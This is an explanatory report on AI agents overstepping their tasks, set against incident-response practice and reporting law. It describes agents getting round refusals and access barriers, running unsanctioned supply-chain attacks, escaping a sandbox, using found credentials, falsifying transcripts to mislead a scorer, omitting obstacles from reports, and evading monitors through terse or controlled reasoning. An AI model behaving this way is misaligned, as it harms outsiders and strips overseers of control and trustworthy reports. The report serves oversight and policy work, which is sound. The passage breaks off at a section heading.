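Agents can handle longer tasks than they used to, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues cite evidence that this ability is growing exponentially. The usual measure is METR's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. It measures what agents can do, and the tasks companies delegate to them are probably shorter, because few companies would hand over a job that an agent fails half the time.

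A better model can also finish a job sooner. In a test covered by Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI asked agents to take control of a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted weakness. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run and took a median of 42.6 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra also always succeeded and took 15.4 hours. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no security team was defending the network.

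Falling costs give companies a reason to run agents more often. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that the new Astra beats its predecessor on a test of multistep professional work at less than a third of the cost. A company that spent the same budget on similar work could run about three times as many tasks. It could also keep the savings, so a lower price suggests that use will grow but not by how much.

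### How often successive models overstep

OpenAI's system card compares Sol and Astra on several kinds of overstepping. The first three rows below are for the models' highest reasoning setting.

| What the agent did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automatic reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
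| Caused an unwanted outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with rules on when to ask for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Received a serious flag in a simulated coding task | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Astra did better in every row, but the gap in office work narrowed once both models had rules on when to ask for approval. Customers get those rules by default, so the improvement they see should be closer to the fifth row than the fourth. For unauthorised transactions, as in the $9,000 example, the rate with the rules fell only from 7.4% to 4.3%. OpenAI deliberately made these tasks confusing, so the rates in real offices should be lower.

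The last row comes closest to everyday work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its own employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had each model redo the final turn with simulated tools. A monitor then flagged anything that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Sol received 73 flags, about one in 740 tasks, and Astra received 34, about one in 1,600. At these rates, Astra could do 2.1 times as many tasks as Sol before its total of serious flags exceeded Sol's.

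Several of Astra's flagged actions resemble the incidents at PocketOS and AWS. In one task, it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages. In another, it changed a safeguard that allowed only reviewed code to go live. Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, although it was flagged less often overall.

Both models in the simulation did the same tasks, but people are likely to give a better model harder jobs and more access. The simulation therefore leaves out one of the main ways capability could raise risk. Each model also redid only one turn, so the results provide little evidence about runs that last for hours.

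Part of the improvement may also be because the monitor missed more problems with Astra. It judged the agents partly by their chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it acts, and Astra's notes are less likely to contain incriminating information. Astra also showed signs of knowing it was in a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Among the tasks where neither model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, but this comparison can't exclude tasks where a model suspected a test without writing it down.

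Later models did not continue the improvement. OpenAI scrapped the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become better at complex tasks but worse at staying within its limits, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It sometimes carried on without asking for permission or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. OpenAI had reduced "model laziness", in which an agent stops before finishing, and its head of safety systems said it was hard to balance persistence with staying in scope. The two can conflict directly, because an agent that gives up when it is blocked will rarely try to get around the restriction.

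In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind, but was more likely to omit known obstacles from its reports. He argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because newer models are better at recognising tests and the challenge keeps growing.

AISI found little change across a different group of models when it counted how often agents cheated in cybersecurity tests by using shortcuts or prohibited actions. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The GPT-5.4 figure comes from 475 runs, so differences of a point or two could easily be chance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

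### AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra

A simulation by AISI produced the opposite result from OpenAI's tests. AISI gave GPT-6 Astra cybersecurity challenges before its release to see whether it would attack targets outside the exercise (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). Other AI models simulated every system, so nobody was harmed. AISI switched off the filters that normally block such attacks.

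Astra completed an out-of-scope supply-chain attack, an attack on software that other people's systems rely on, in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the GPT-5.5 figure comes from a smaller set of tests.

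These rates depend on both how often a model attempts attacks and how skilled it is, so a weaker model that tried just as often would complete fewer. Skill may not explain the whole difference, because AISI found that Astra also engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than the earlier models. The cause of the difference matters less to outsiders, who suffer more from a completed attack than from a failed one.

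Astra attacked out-of-scope targets much less often when its instructions were clearer. OpenAI's system card reports that it did so in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't say whether internet access was in bounds, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. It is unclear why AISI later published a rate of 29.2% instead of 12%. Even 0.4% would be a high rate for an agent that a company runs thousands of times, but the drop suggests that the unstated limit caused much of the problem. AISI's real incident in July also involved an unstated limit.

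Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which neither earlier model did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automated, so asking is an improvement only if a person is there to answer.

AISI considers the main limitation to be that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. It might have attacked only because it thought nothing real was at stake. That possibility offers limited reassurance because models can fail to tell real systems from simulated ones. Mythos 5 repeatedly described real systems as simulated while breaking into them.

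The results from OpenAI and AISI are hard to reconcile. In OpenAI's test with a planted target, Astra also faced a very hard cybersecurity task with an unwritten limit, and it never attacked the target. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions this result because Astra may have recognised the test. The same doubt applies to AISI's result, in the other direction. At the least, Astra's rate of overstepping varies between set-ups, so a deployer can't apply the rate from either test to its own work.

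### Whether anyone can stop them

The third factor depends on whether someone notices an out-of-scope action in time to block it. OpenAI has extended its monitoring to all of Astra's tool use, both inside the company and among customers. For internal work, the monitoring system can page staff who can stop a run.

Stopping an agent can take much longer than detecting a problem. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a training run on 20 September in which an agent that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half more hours to stop the run. The faster an agent works, the more it can do during such a delay. At PocketOS, the deletion took nine seconds, so only an automatic block could have prevented it.

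Monitoring may also become less effective as models improve. OpenAI found that Astra's working notes are shorter than Sol's and often omit the evidence a monitor needs. Astra also has more control over what it writes in its notes, which could let it keep incriminating thoughts out of them. Researchers tested this control by giving the models odd rules for their notes, such as alternating capital and small letters. Among notes of similar length, Astra followed the rule in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5.

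In a test, OpenAI told Astra to sabotage a simulated version of OpenAI's own systems and hide the attempt. Astra was much better than Sol at evading monitors that saw only its notes, but it almost never evaded a very sensitive monitor that could also see its actions. The monitoring system OpenAI actually uses did worse than the sensitive monitor because it sometimes failed to give the sabotage the top priority level, which pages the security team.

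OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, even when instructed to evade the monitors. Because of those instructions, the tests measure Astra's ability to evade monitors rather than how often it would try. In a few cases, though, knowing about a monitor was enough for Astra to try to evade it.

More capable agents can also defeat other controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that in testing, the model broke out of a sandbox and ran commands on the machine outside it. A defence that stopped Sol may not stop Astra, so the share of attempts that get through could rise even if no controls were removed.

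People can probably still stop a rogue agent once they know about it. METR judges that some of its 44 catalogued incidents came close to the severity needed for an agent to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which it runs without authorisation. But keeping one going against a determined effort to shut it down appeared well beyond the agents' observed abilities. METR collected most of these cases before either Astra model was released.

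The share of out-of-scope actions that controls stop is unknown. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The study covered service problems in general, so the share that people report could be very different for out-of-scope actions by agents. Sidhu and colleagues also point out that AI has no widely adopted system for tracking near misses. Without one, a company may know which actions got through but not how many it blocked.

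### Why better models might cause fewer incidents

Many incidents begin with a misunderstanding, and a more capable model should misunderstand less. A better model might have checked what the PocketOS volume held before deleting it. When OpenAI simulated office work without approval rules, Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of runs and Astra in none. Astra also did better without approval rules than Sol did with them, which suggests it needs less guidance to tell what people would object to.

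Developers can also train models to avoid failures they have already seen. Sol followed improper instructions from a simulated message board in 52% of runs, and Astra never did. In a separate test by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception, Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. If a model still oversteps too often, its developer can hold it back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Better models can be more effective at monitoring agents. If these improvements reduce the chance of an overstep faster than companies give agents more work, total incidents will fall.

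Apollo doubts how much its result shows, because Astra often wrote in its notes that it was being evaluated. AISI raises another weakness of training against known failures: testers also need to find failures that no earlier model has had, and nobody has a reliable way to do this. Withholding a bad model from release protects customers, but the Hugging Face attack showed that it doesn't protect outsiders while the developer is still training and testing the model.

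The argument also assumes that people won't respond to a safer agent by trusting it with more. An agent that makes half as many mistakes can still do more damage if people give it access to ten times as much. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far and also as the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up more dangerous climbs. Verma and Tkeshelashvili object that the public are more like passengers on an aircraft than climbers who chose the mountain. That is a fair criticism about who bears the risk, but it doesn't affect Anthropic's point that a more careful agent can bring more risk.

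The argument that more capable agents cause more incidents also has gaps. People who make it often assume that growth in use automatically brings wider access, but a deployer can run an agent ten times as often and still not let it delete anything. AISI's result also comes from hacking tasks without the usual filters, so it is more relevant to developers' own tests than to an office that pays bills. Shaffer Shane and colleagues take neither side. They think capability could make models better at scheming and alignment work could make them less inclined to scheme, but they consider both unproven.

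### Forecasts and what would refute them

OpenAI's coding simulation predicts that Astra will receive about half as many serious flags as Sol on the same internal work, or roughly one in 1,600 tasks. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's work with tools, so it could check this prediction against real use. It warns that the estimate is less reliable for customers, whose work differs from that of its employees.

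Three other published predictions are less specific and give neither a number of incidents nor a date, so a year with few incidents wouldn't disprove them. Anthropic, as quoted by Verma and Tkeshelashvili, called the risk of significantly harmful outcomes from Mythos Preview's misaligned actions "very low, but higher than for previous models". AISI thinks it's possible that Astra would attempt unsanctioned attacks outside a simulation. OpenAI expects to soon be much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour if its models' reasoning keeps getting harder to monitor at the current pace.

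Better evidence could count against either side:

- **If capability raises the total**, incidents should increase as companies adopt better models for more work. The claim would be wrong if total incidents fell over several generations of models while agents took more steps and investigators searched for incidents just as thoroughly.
- **If capability lowers the total**, each new model should overstep less often per step, including on long tasks with real access. The claim would be wrong if rates in real use stayed level or rose while test scores improved, or if the rate per step fell but total incidents still grew.

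A developer could test both claims by publishing, for each model, how many steps its agents took, how many out-of-scope actions the developer detected, and what share of those it blocked. Outside reviewers would also need to check a random sample of runs that raised no alert, because otherwise a new model would look safer if the monitor missed more of its out-of-scope actions.

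## Responding to an incident and reporting it

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to reorder stock. One night, a supplier's ordering page rejects an order because no delivery slot is free. The agent searches the retailer's files and finds a password that a supplier employee once emailed. It uses the password to sign in to the supplier's warehouse system and moves another shop's delivery to make room. Nobody told it to do this. The retailer's staff notice two days later, and the supplier puts the delivery back in an afternoon. Nobody is hurt, and the agent sees no personal data.

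The retailer has to decide what to switch off, what to keep as evidence, when to let the agent work again and whom to tell. The ten voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 cover all four decisions. Laws in Europe, California and New York require reports of some AI incidents, but these laws cover much less than the practices do.

### Why existing definitions did not fit

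NIST's standard guide to handling computer security incidents, SP 800-61, uses the US legal definition of an incident, which covers events that endanger an information system "without lawful authority" as well as violations of a law or a security policy. The supplier clearly has an incident, because somebody signed in to its system without permission. The retailer's case is less clear, because its own systems are intact and its agent searched files it was allowed to read.

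The definition fits even less well when an agent does all its damage inside its operator's own systems. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) summarises the more than 80 substantive comments NIST received in March 2026 on how to secure AI agents. Anthropic and Microsoft both argued that SP 800-61 and FISMA, the federal information security law, do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

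The phrase "without lawful authority" is hard to apply to agents. If an operator gives an agent an account that can delete records, and the agent deletes the wrong ones, nobody has broken in. The deletion could still count as a policy violation, but only if a policy prohibited it. Many limits on agents are unwritten assumptions, which is why the agencies' definition of a control incident includes implicit limits.

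Most commenters, including Amazon and Microsoft, wanted NIST to extend its existing guidance rather than create a separate system. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to add a section on security incidents involving AI to SP 800-61, and may add another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The October practices are a separate document, but they draw on SP 800-61 and link many of their steps to entries in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general catalogue of security measures.

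At a NIST workshop in May 2026, more than 400 participants discussed why ordinary incident response can fail with agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* lists several of the problems they found. Tools that monitor networks and user accounts may miss an agent's unauthorised actions. Disconnecting one computer may not stop an agent that can act through several connected services. Investigators may be unable to reproduce what happened, because an AI system can respond differently to similar conditions.

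### Prepare: practices 1 and 2

Much of the preparation for an incident is ordinary security work. An organisation lists its systems and their risks, gives each account as little access as possible, manages its passwords and keys, keeps clean backups, and rehearses its response. NIST, NSA and CISA add steps because agents act on their own and don't always behave the same way.

Practice 1 covers technical controls. An operator gives each agent only the information, systems and tools its task requires. Where possible, the operator also restricts the agent to approved network addresses, which it reaches through a gateway that the operator monitors. Either measure could have stopped the retailer's agent, whose task did not require searching old email or opening the supplier's warehouse system.

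The operator also tells the agent what the task includes and what is out of bounds. Anthropic and AISI had not done this clearly when their agents acted against real outsiders in 2026. Clear instructions are easy to give, but Anthropic's experiments with reminders suggest that the effect of instructions can fade within a few steps, so they can't replace limits on access.

Some of the other measures would be unusual for ordinary software. The agencies advise operators to run agents on machines that are discarded after one use, and to block communication between agents outside the intended channels. OpenAI's agents coordinated their attack on Hugging Face through a shared package store, which this advice would rule out. The agencies also advise operators to look for ways an agent could keep running without permission, especially by copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained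 model) or by using the model where its use isn't monitored.

The agencies tell operators to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit weak points. An operator should therefore decide in advance how to respond to particular events and automate those responses. It should have both people and AI systems test these controls before relying on them. However, AI systems should do this testing only where an out-of-scope action could not harm critical systems, because the test itself could otherwise cause an incident.

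Practice 2 covers the organisation: the operator sets criteria for recognising incidents and near misses and scoring their severity, runs drills, and brings in independent auditors. It also gives outsiders a way to report problems. If the supplier sees a strange login the next morning, it needs to be able to reach someone at the retailer who can switch the agent off. Outsiders can notice an incident before the operator does, as Hugging Face did when it noticed its own break-in before OpenAI.

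Before a training run, evaluation or deployment, the operator assesses the risks, and work starts only if senior leaders accept them. The National Law Review notes that one assessment can cover several runs. A company that starts thousands of runs could hardly ask its executives to approve each one, but an assessment that covers many runs may miss a fault in a single test environment.

### Detect: practices 3 and 4

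Under Practice 3, operators should define the limits of each agent's work and monitor the model, the software that gives it tools, the computer it runs on and the network for anything outside those limits. The agencies also recommend "canaries", traps that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it shouldn't. The retailer could leave a decoy password in an old email and set an alarm to go off if anyone tries to use it.

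Practice 4 is to protect the monitors. Agents should have no access to the monitoring software or its logs. Operators should attack their own monitors to find weaknesses, and should treat anything an agent writes as a possible attempt to exploit the monitor that reads it. An agent can also mislead a monitor without attacking it. Anthropic's monitor, for example, missed most of what Mythos 5 did because the agent described real systems as simulated and the monitor accepted that description.

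*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that leading developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain their models during tests. They do this because there is far too much data for people to read. The October practices accept AI monitors but warn against relying on them alone.

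A retailer probably already has security software but too few people to watch another system. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* advises companies to send records of an agent's actions to their existing security tools, since staff may ignore a separate screen. Companies also need a register of what each agent is supposed to do. Without one, the software can't flag signing in to a supplier's warehouse as unusual for an agent that orders stock.

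The retailer will miss new problems if it sets alarms only for known ones. But an alarm for every unusual action will keep staff busy with harmless events, and they may overlook a serious one.

### Respond: practices 5 and 6

The operator has to stop the agent and keep the evidence of what it did. Deleting the machine the agent runs on may be the quickest way to stop it, but this can also destroy that evidence.

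Under Practice 5, operators should therefore preserve whatever an investigation will need, including the model's weights, the environment it ran in, and logs from the sandbox and network. Logs should be timestamped and hard to alter, and should include each tool the agent used and the reasoning it wrote down. Operators should also record actions that the controls rejected. If the retailer's agent tried three other passwords before it found one that worked, those attempts would help investigators tell whether it had misunderstood its access or was looking for a way around a refusal.

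The agencies say people should check the most important facts. Operators who use AI to analyse an incident should also use a model from a different family than the one involved, because a closely related model might make the same mistake or accept the same false explanation.

Practice 6 calls for software to automatically stop the agents involved and pause similar ones. Staff then cancel any passwords or keys the agents obtained, rebuild affected systems, and look for hidden ways back in. They also check whether similar agents took part or got past the same control. If the retailer runs one copy of its agent for each region, it should pause and check all of them, because any copy that can search the same mailbox could find the same password.

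A retailer can't follow all of this advice, because it usually rents its model from a developer and has no weights to preserve. SC Media's guide gives a list that suits deployers better:

- the instructions and other text the agent was working from
- the tools it could use
- a log of its actions and decisions
- a record of who had given it what authority
- what it produced and where that went
- a copy of its settings at the time

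Settings are easy to overlook because they can change long before anyone discovers a problem. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that companies that pay for AI security tests should be able to find out months later whether a faulty set-up affected their runs. The evaluator can tell them only if it recorded each run's configuration.

Lawyers writing in the National Law Review point out that keeping every record may conflict with a company's rules on privacy and deleting old data. They advise companies to settle these conflicts before an incident. If a company waits, its deletion schedule may already have removed the logs.

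### Recover: practice 7

The agencies' conditions for restarting an agent are stricter than fixing the fault and switching it back on. The operator should:

1. Rebuild from versions it has verified, including the model's weights, the software around the model and the settings of its tools.
2. Fix or report any weakness that the agent exploited.
3. Check that monitoring, logging, network limits, shutdown mechanisms and limits on permissions all work.
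4. Show that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions against them.
5. Record the decision to restart and the risk that remains, and prepare a report on what happened.
6. Get senior leaders to accept the remaining risk.

The fourth condition is the most demanding. Cancelling the leaked password would fix the weakness the retailer's agent used, but the agent might find another password the next time it runs out of delivery slots. A replay would show whether the new limits stop the agent from searching the mailbox at all. When OpenAI resumed testing in July after fixing only the flaws it had found, agents reached the internet again the next day.

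A successful replay of an incident proves only that the controls stop that sequence of actions. The agent may act differently on the next run, so the operator also needs to test variations.

Incidents during training are harder to handle because training can change how a model behaves afterwards. The agencies warn that a badly designed recovery could reinforce the behaviour that led to the incident or make it harder to detect next time. For example, if a developer penalises a model whenever its working notes mention breaking a rule, the model might stop mentioning it but continue to break the rule.

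### Report: practices 8, 9 and 10

Under Practice 8, operators should tell everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including third parties that were not its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with those parties' investigators. In the example, the retailer would call the supplier and send it a record of what the agent opened and changed. The shop whose delivery moved might hear only from the supplier, since the shop's own systems were never involved.

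Operators should also share lessons with the other companies that build, test or host the agent. In 2026, an agent in a test that Irregular had set up for OpenAI attacked a real website whose name matched the fictional target. Irregular later said that the incidents its customers had publicly disclosed all came from the same issue in one test scenario. A warning from the first customer to find the problem could have helped the others.

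Practice 9 covers reporting to the government. Operators first meet any legal duty to report, such as a duty to tell CISA about a cybersecurity incident. They can then voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA about control incidents and near misses. These reports should explain what the agent did without permission, why it did so, and which systems it affected.

CISA updated its ordinary reporting form on 9 November. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), the form covers malware, hacking, insider threats and social engineering (tricking people into giving access), and uses a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. The supplier could use it to describe its break-in, but the retailer would struggle to describe an agent that it had authorised and that nobody had attacked.

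Under Practice 10, organisations should publish details of an incident where appropriate. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that they should do so as early as feasible, which leaves the timing largely up to them.

### Criticisms of the practices

Parnes, who works for the security company Mitiga, objects that the practices cover what developers and testers should do but offer little to the organisations their agents harm. Mitiga sells security services to potential victims, so it would benefit from guidance aimed at them, but the objection is largely correct. The practices call for victims to receive a warning and a transcript, but include no guidance on how to recognise an agent in their systems or what to do before the warning comes. Two organisations whose systems Anthropic's models had entered didn't know about it until Anthropic contacted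 them.

CISA said the guidance was particularly for unreleased, cutting-edge agents with reduced safeguards, and for other high-risk systems that are not public. The summer's incidents mostly involved such agents. The practices "may also apply" to companies that deploy highly capable agents, but a retailer would have to work out for itself which steps it can take.

Parnes also criticises the exclusion of hijacked agents. If a fraudster's email had told the retailer's agent to enter the supplier's system, the agencies would not count this as a control incident, because the agent's action, directed by an adversary, would not be the primary cause. Their definitions include this rule but don't explain it. One likely reason is that ordinary security guidance already covers attackers, and NIST's planned update would cover attacks on AI systems separately.

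The exclusion matters more after the emergency than during it. The retailer would stop the agent, cancel the password and save the logs whether or not an attacker was involved, and it would not yet know which was true. But later it might report one event and leave out another that did the same damage to the same supplier. A report form that accepted both kinds of event and let the retailer list the cause as "unknown" at first would avoid this problem.

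Parnes also complains that the practices overlook the identity an agent uses when it signs in. NIST addressed part of this on 27 October, when it published ten principles for agent identity. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and only minimal and temporary access. With such an identity, the retailer's logs would show which agent did what, but the supplier's logs would still show only its own employee's login, because the agent used that person's password. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten principles.

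Johnson reports that critics think OpenAI and Anthropic depend too much on a few small research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, for independent checks, and should use established incident response firms. A response firm is better placed to establish what an intruder did on Hugging Face's servers, while METR and Redwood have more experience working out why a model did it. The practices don't require the use of either kind of organisation.

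The most basic objection to the practices is that they are voluntary. The agencies describe them as a guide to emerging methods whose details will keep changing as new technical solutions appear, which is a reason not to fix those details in law yet. Trade associations had also asked NIST for voluntary guidance, and ACT, which represents app developers, warned that rules designed for the largest companies could shut out small ones. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that members of a NIST consortium group on agents commented on the document before publication.

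Voluntary guidance can still have legal effects. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to use NIST standards to judge reasonable care, and government buyers to require them. The National Law Review makes a similar prediction about the October practices. If they are right, a company that ignored the guidance would face consequences only after someone sued it or refused to buy from it. That would do little to help a victim who never learns that an agent was involved.

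### Laws that require a report

Several laws require reports of AI incidents, and banks have additional reporting rules. Sidhu and colleagues show that the AI laws require reports of narrower categories of event and don't define a general "AI incident".

The EU's AI Act uses the term "serious incident". This means that an AI system directly or indirectly caused one of four things:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
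- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

California's SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident" for four kinds of event. The first is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights that results in death or injury. A frontier model is one trained with an exceptionally large amount of computing power. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, and the third is loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This deception counts even if nobody has been harmed, unless it happened in a test designed to provoke it.

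New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses California's definition. An earlier version would have applied only to much larger harms, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage.

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
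| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Serious incident | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National market surveillance authority | Set by each member state |
| California SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority for the 24-hour report | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
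| New York RAISE Act | Developer of a frontier model | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Of the EU's two duties, Article 55 applies to the companies behind the most powerful general models, and Article 73 applies to providers of systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used for recruitment or credit scoring. An amending law, the Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to a July 2026 article in the National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Providers will therefore probably file few reports under Article 73 before those dates.

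California and New York set different deadlines for reporting the same event, so a developer also has to check Illinois SB 315.

The attack on Hugging Face shows how hard California's definition can be to apply. No injuries are publicly known, so the deception clause is the most likely ground for a report. OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of some transcripts, apparently to mislead an automated scorer. The exception for tests probably wouldn't apply, because the exercises were designed to measure hacking, not to provoke deception. But it is debatable whether fooling a scorer counts as getting around the developer's controls, and whether it materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The developer must decide both questions first, and it may prefer not to report.

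### The retailer's incident under each regime

In the hypothetical case, an agent entered another company's system without permission and changed its records. None of the regimes below requires anyone to report the incident.

| Regime | Is a report required? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 practices | No, but they recommend one | They are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test agents |
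| EU AI Act, Article 55 | No | The model's developer would report, but a moved delivery is not a serious incident |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No | A stock-ordering agent is unlikely to be high-risk, and the harm was not serious |
| California SB 53 | No | Nobody was hurt, and the agent didn't deceive the model's developer |
| New York RAISE Act | No | It uses California's definition |
| CIRCIA, the US law on cyber incidents in critical infrastructure | No | Its reporting rule is not yet in force |

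CIRCIA may eventually require a report of a similar event. According to MeriTalk, the CIRCIA rule would give covered organisations 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident. The rule was still under White House review on 11 November. The supplier might be covered if it distributed food or medicine, but the duty to report would probably fall on the supplier as the victim, not on the retailer whose agent broke in. A Senate bill mentioned by The Vanguard USA also has a 72-hour deadline, but would apply only to large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon.

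If the agent had read customers' names and addresses, ordinary data protection law might have required a report. If it had delayed a medicine and a patient had been injured, the loss-of-control clause in California's SB 53 could have required the model's developer to report it, provided that the agent ran on a frontier model and the event counted as a loss of control. But the developer might not know about the event, because the retailer would have the logs and complaints, and SB 53 doesn't require the retailer to report it.

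Contracts could fill part of this gap. According to ExecutiveGov's account of the May workshop, participants wanted stronger terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities. The retailer's contracts with its agent vendor and its supplier could require each party to tell the other about an uninstructed action within two days. The shop whose delivery was moved would still have no right to be told, because it has no contract with the retailer.

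### Mandatory reports or protected voluntary ones

Lawmakers could require more companies to report more events, or make voluntary reporting safer and easier. Sidhu and colleagues consider the right balance between these approaches an open problem. The EU requires reports only of serious incidents. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology have argued for requiring reports of all AI incidents, however minor, and of near misses.

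The main argument for a broad duty to report is that small events can reveal a large problem. If an agent product has used borrowed passwords at 200 retailers, its vendor needs to change it, but nobody will see the pattern unless the retailers report to the same place. Each retailer may see only one misplaced delivery, which may look like a matter for the two companies involved. Other industries already collect reports of near misses for this reason.

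A broad duty to report would also produce many reports. If each of 10,000 companies had one near miss a week, the authority would receive more than 500,000 reports a year. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the burden depends partly on whether people have to read each one. The authority could use software to sort the reports, but a new kind of failure might then go unnoticed because it doesn't fit any existing category.

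A duty to report near misses would also be hard to enforce. An authority can ask why a company didn't report a break-in that a victim noticed, but it usually can't know about a near miss unless the company reports it. A company that doesn't monitor its agents won't know of any near misses to report, so the law could place the heaviest burden on the companies with the best monitoring.

Voluntary reporting avoids some of these problems, but a company takes a risk when it describes its own mistakes. The October practices give operators somewhere to report near misses. However, the National Law Review notes that they don't address legal privilege, which lets a company keep some communications with its lawyers out of court. It advises companies to have lawyers direct their investigations where appropriate to preserve that protection. This advice is sensible for the company, but it could discourage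 staff from sharing what they learn.

A law could protect companies that report voluntarily by barring regulators from fining them on the basis of their own reports, keeping the reports out of lawsuits, or removing company names before others read them. Each protection would encourage openness but disadvantage victims who might need the report to prove what happened to them. Protecting only reports of near misses could limit the harm to victims, because a near miss by definition did not become a control incident.

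Mandatory and voluntary reporting can work together. A mandatory duty makes most sense when an agent has entered an outsider's system, because the victim may not know and the company has a reason to keep quiet. Protected voluntary reporting suits near misses better, because an authority can't easily check whether companies are reporting them and the main purpose is to learn. Current laws, however, mostly base the duty to report on how serious the harm was, so an agent can enter another company's system without triggering a report if it does little damage there.

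The design of the reporting form also affects what anyone can learn from an incident. Sidhu and colleagues found that the European Commission's draft template covers harm to users, which would leave out the supplier, since it never used the agent. The OECD's proposed framework also covers affected businesses. The Commission requests the date an incident ended but doesn't specify whether that means when the company fixed the system or when the harm stopped. At the retailer, those could be different days, because the supplier might restore the delivery before anyone has stopped the agent from searching old email.

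The Commission asks for only a likely cause at first and expects a fuller explanation later. This suits agent incidents, where it can take weeks to establish whether anyone directed the agent. Under the OECD's and the Georgetown researchers' frameworks, companies would give more detail about causes from the start, which would make reports easier to compare but could lead companies to guess. Sidhu and colleagues mention handling uncertain dates by marking each one as known, estimated or unknown, and the same labels would work for causes.

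## How companies and financial supervisors manage agents as operational risk

Most work on operational risk happens before anything goes wrong. Banks have the most developed routine for this work because supervisors inspect it. For example, a bank might use an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices, matches them to orders and sends the money, and a person must approve any payment above $5,000.

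### The working cycle

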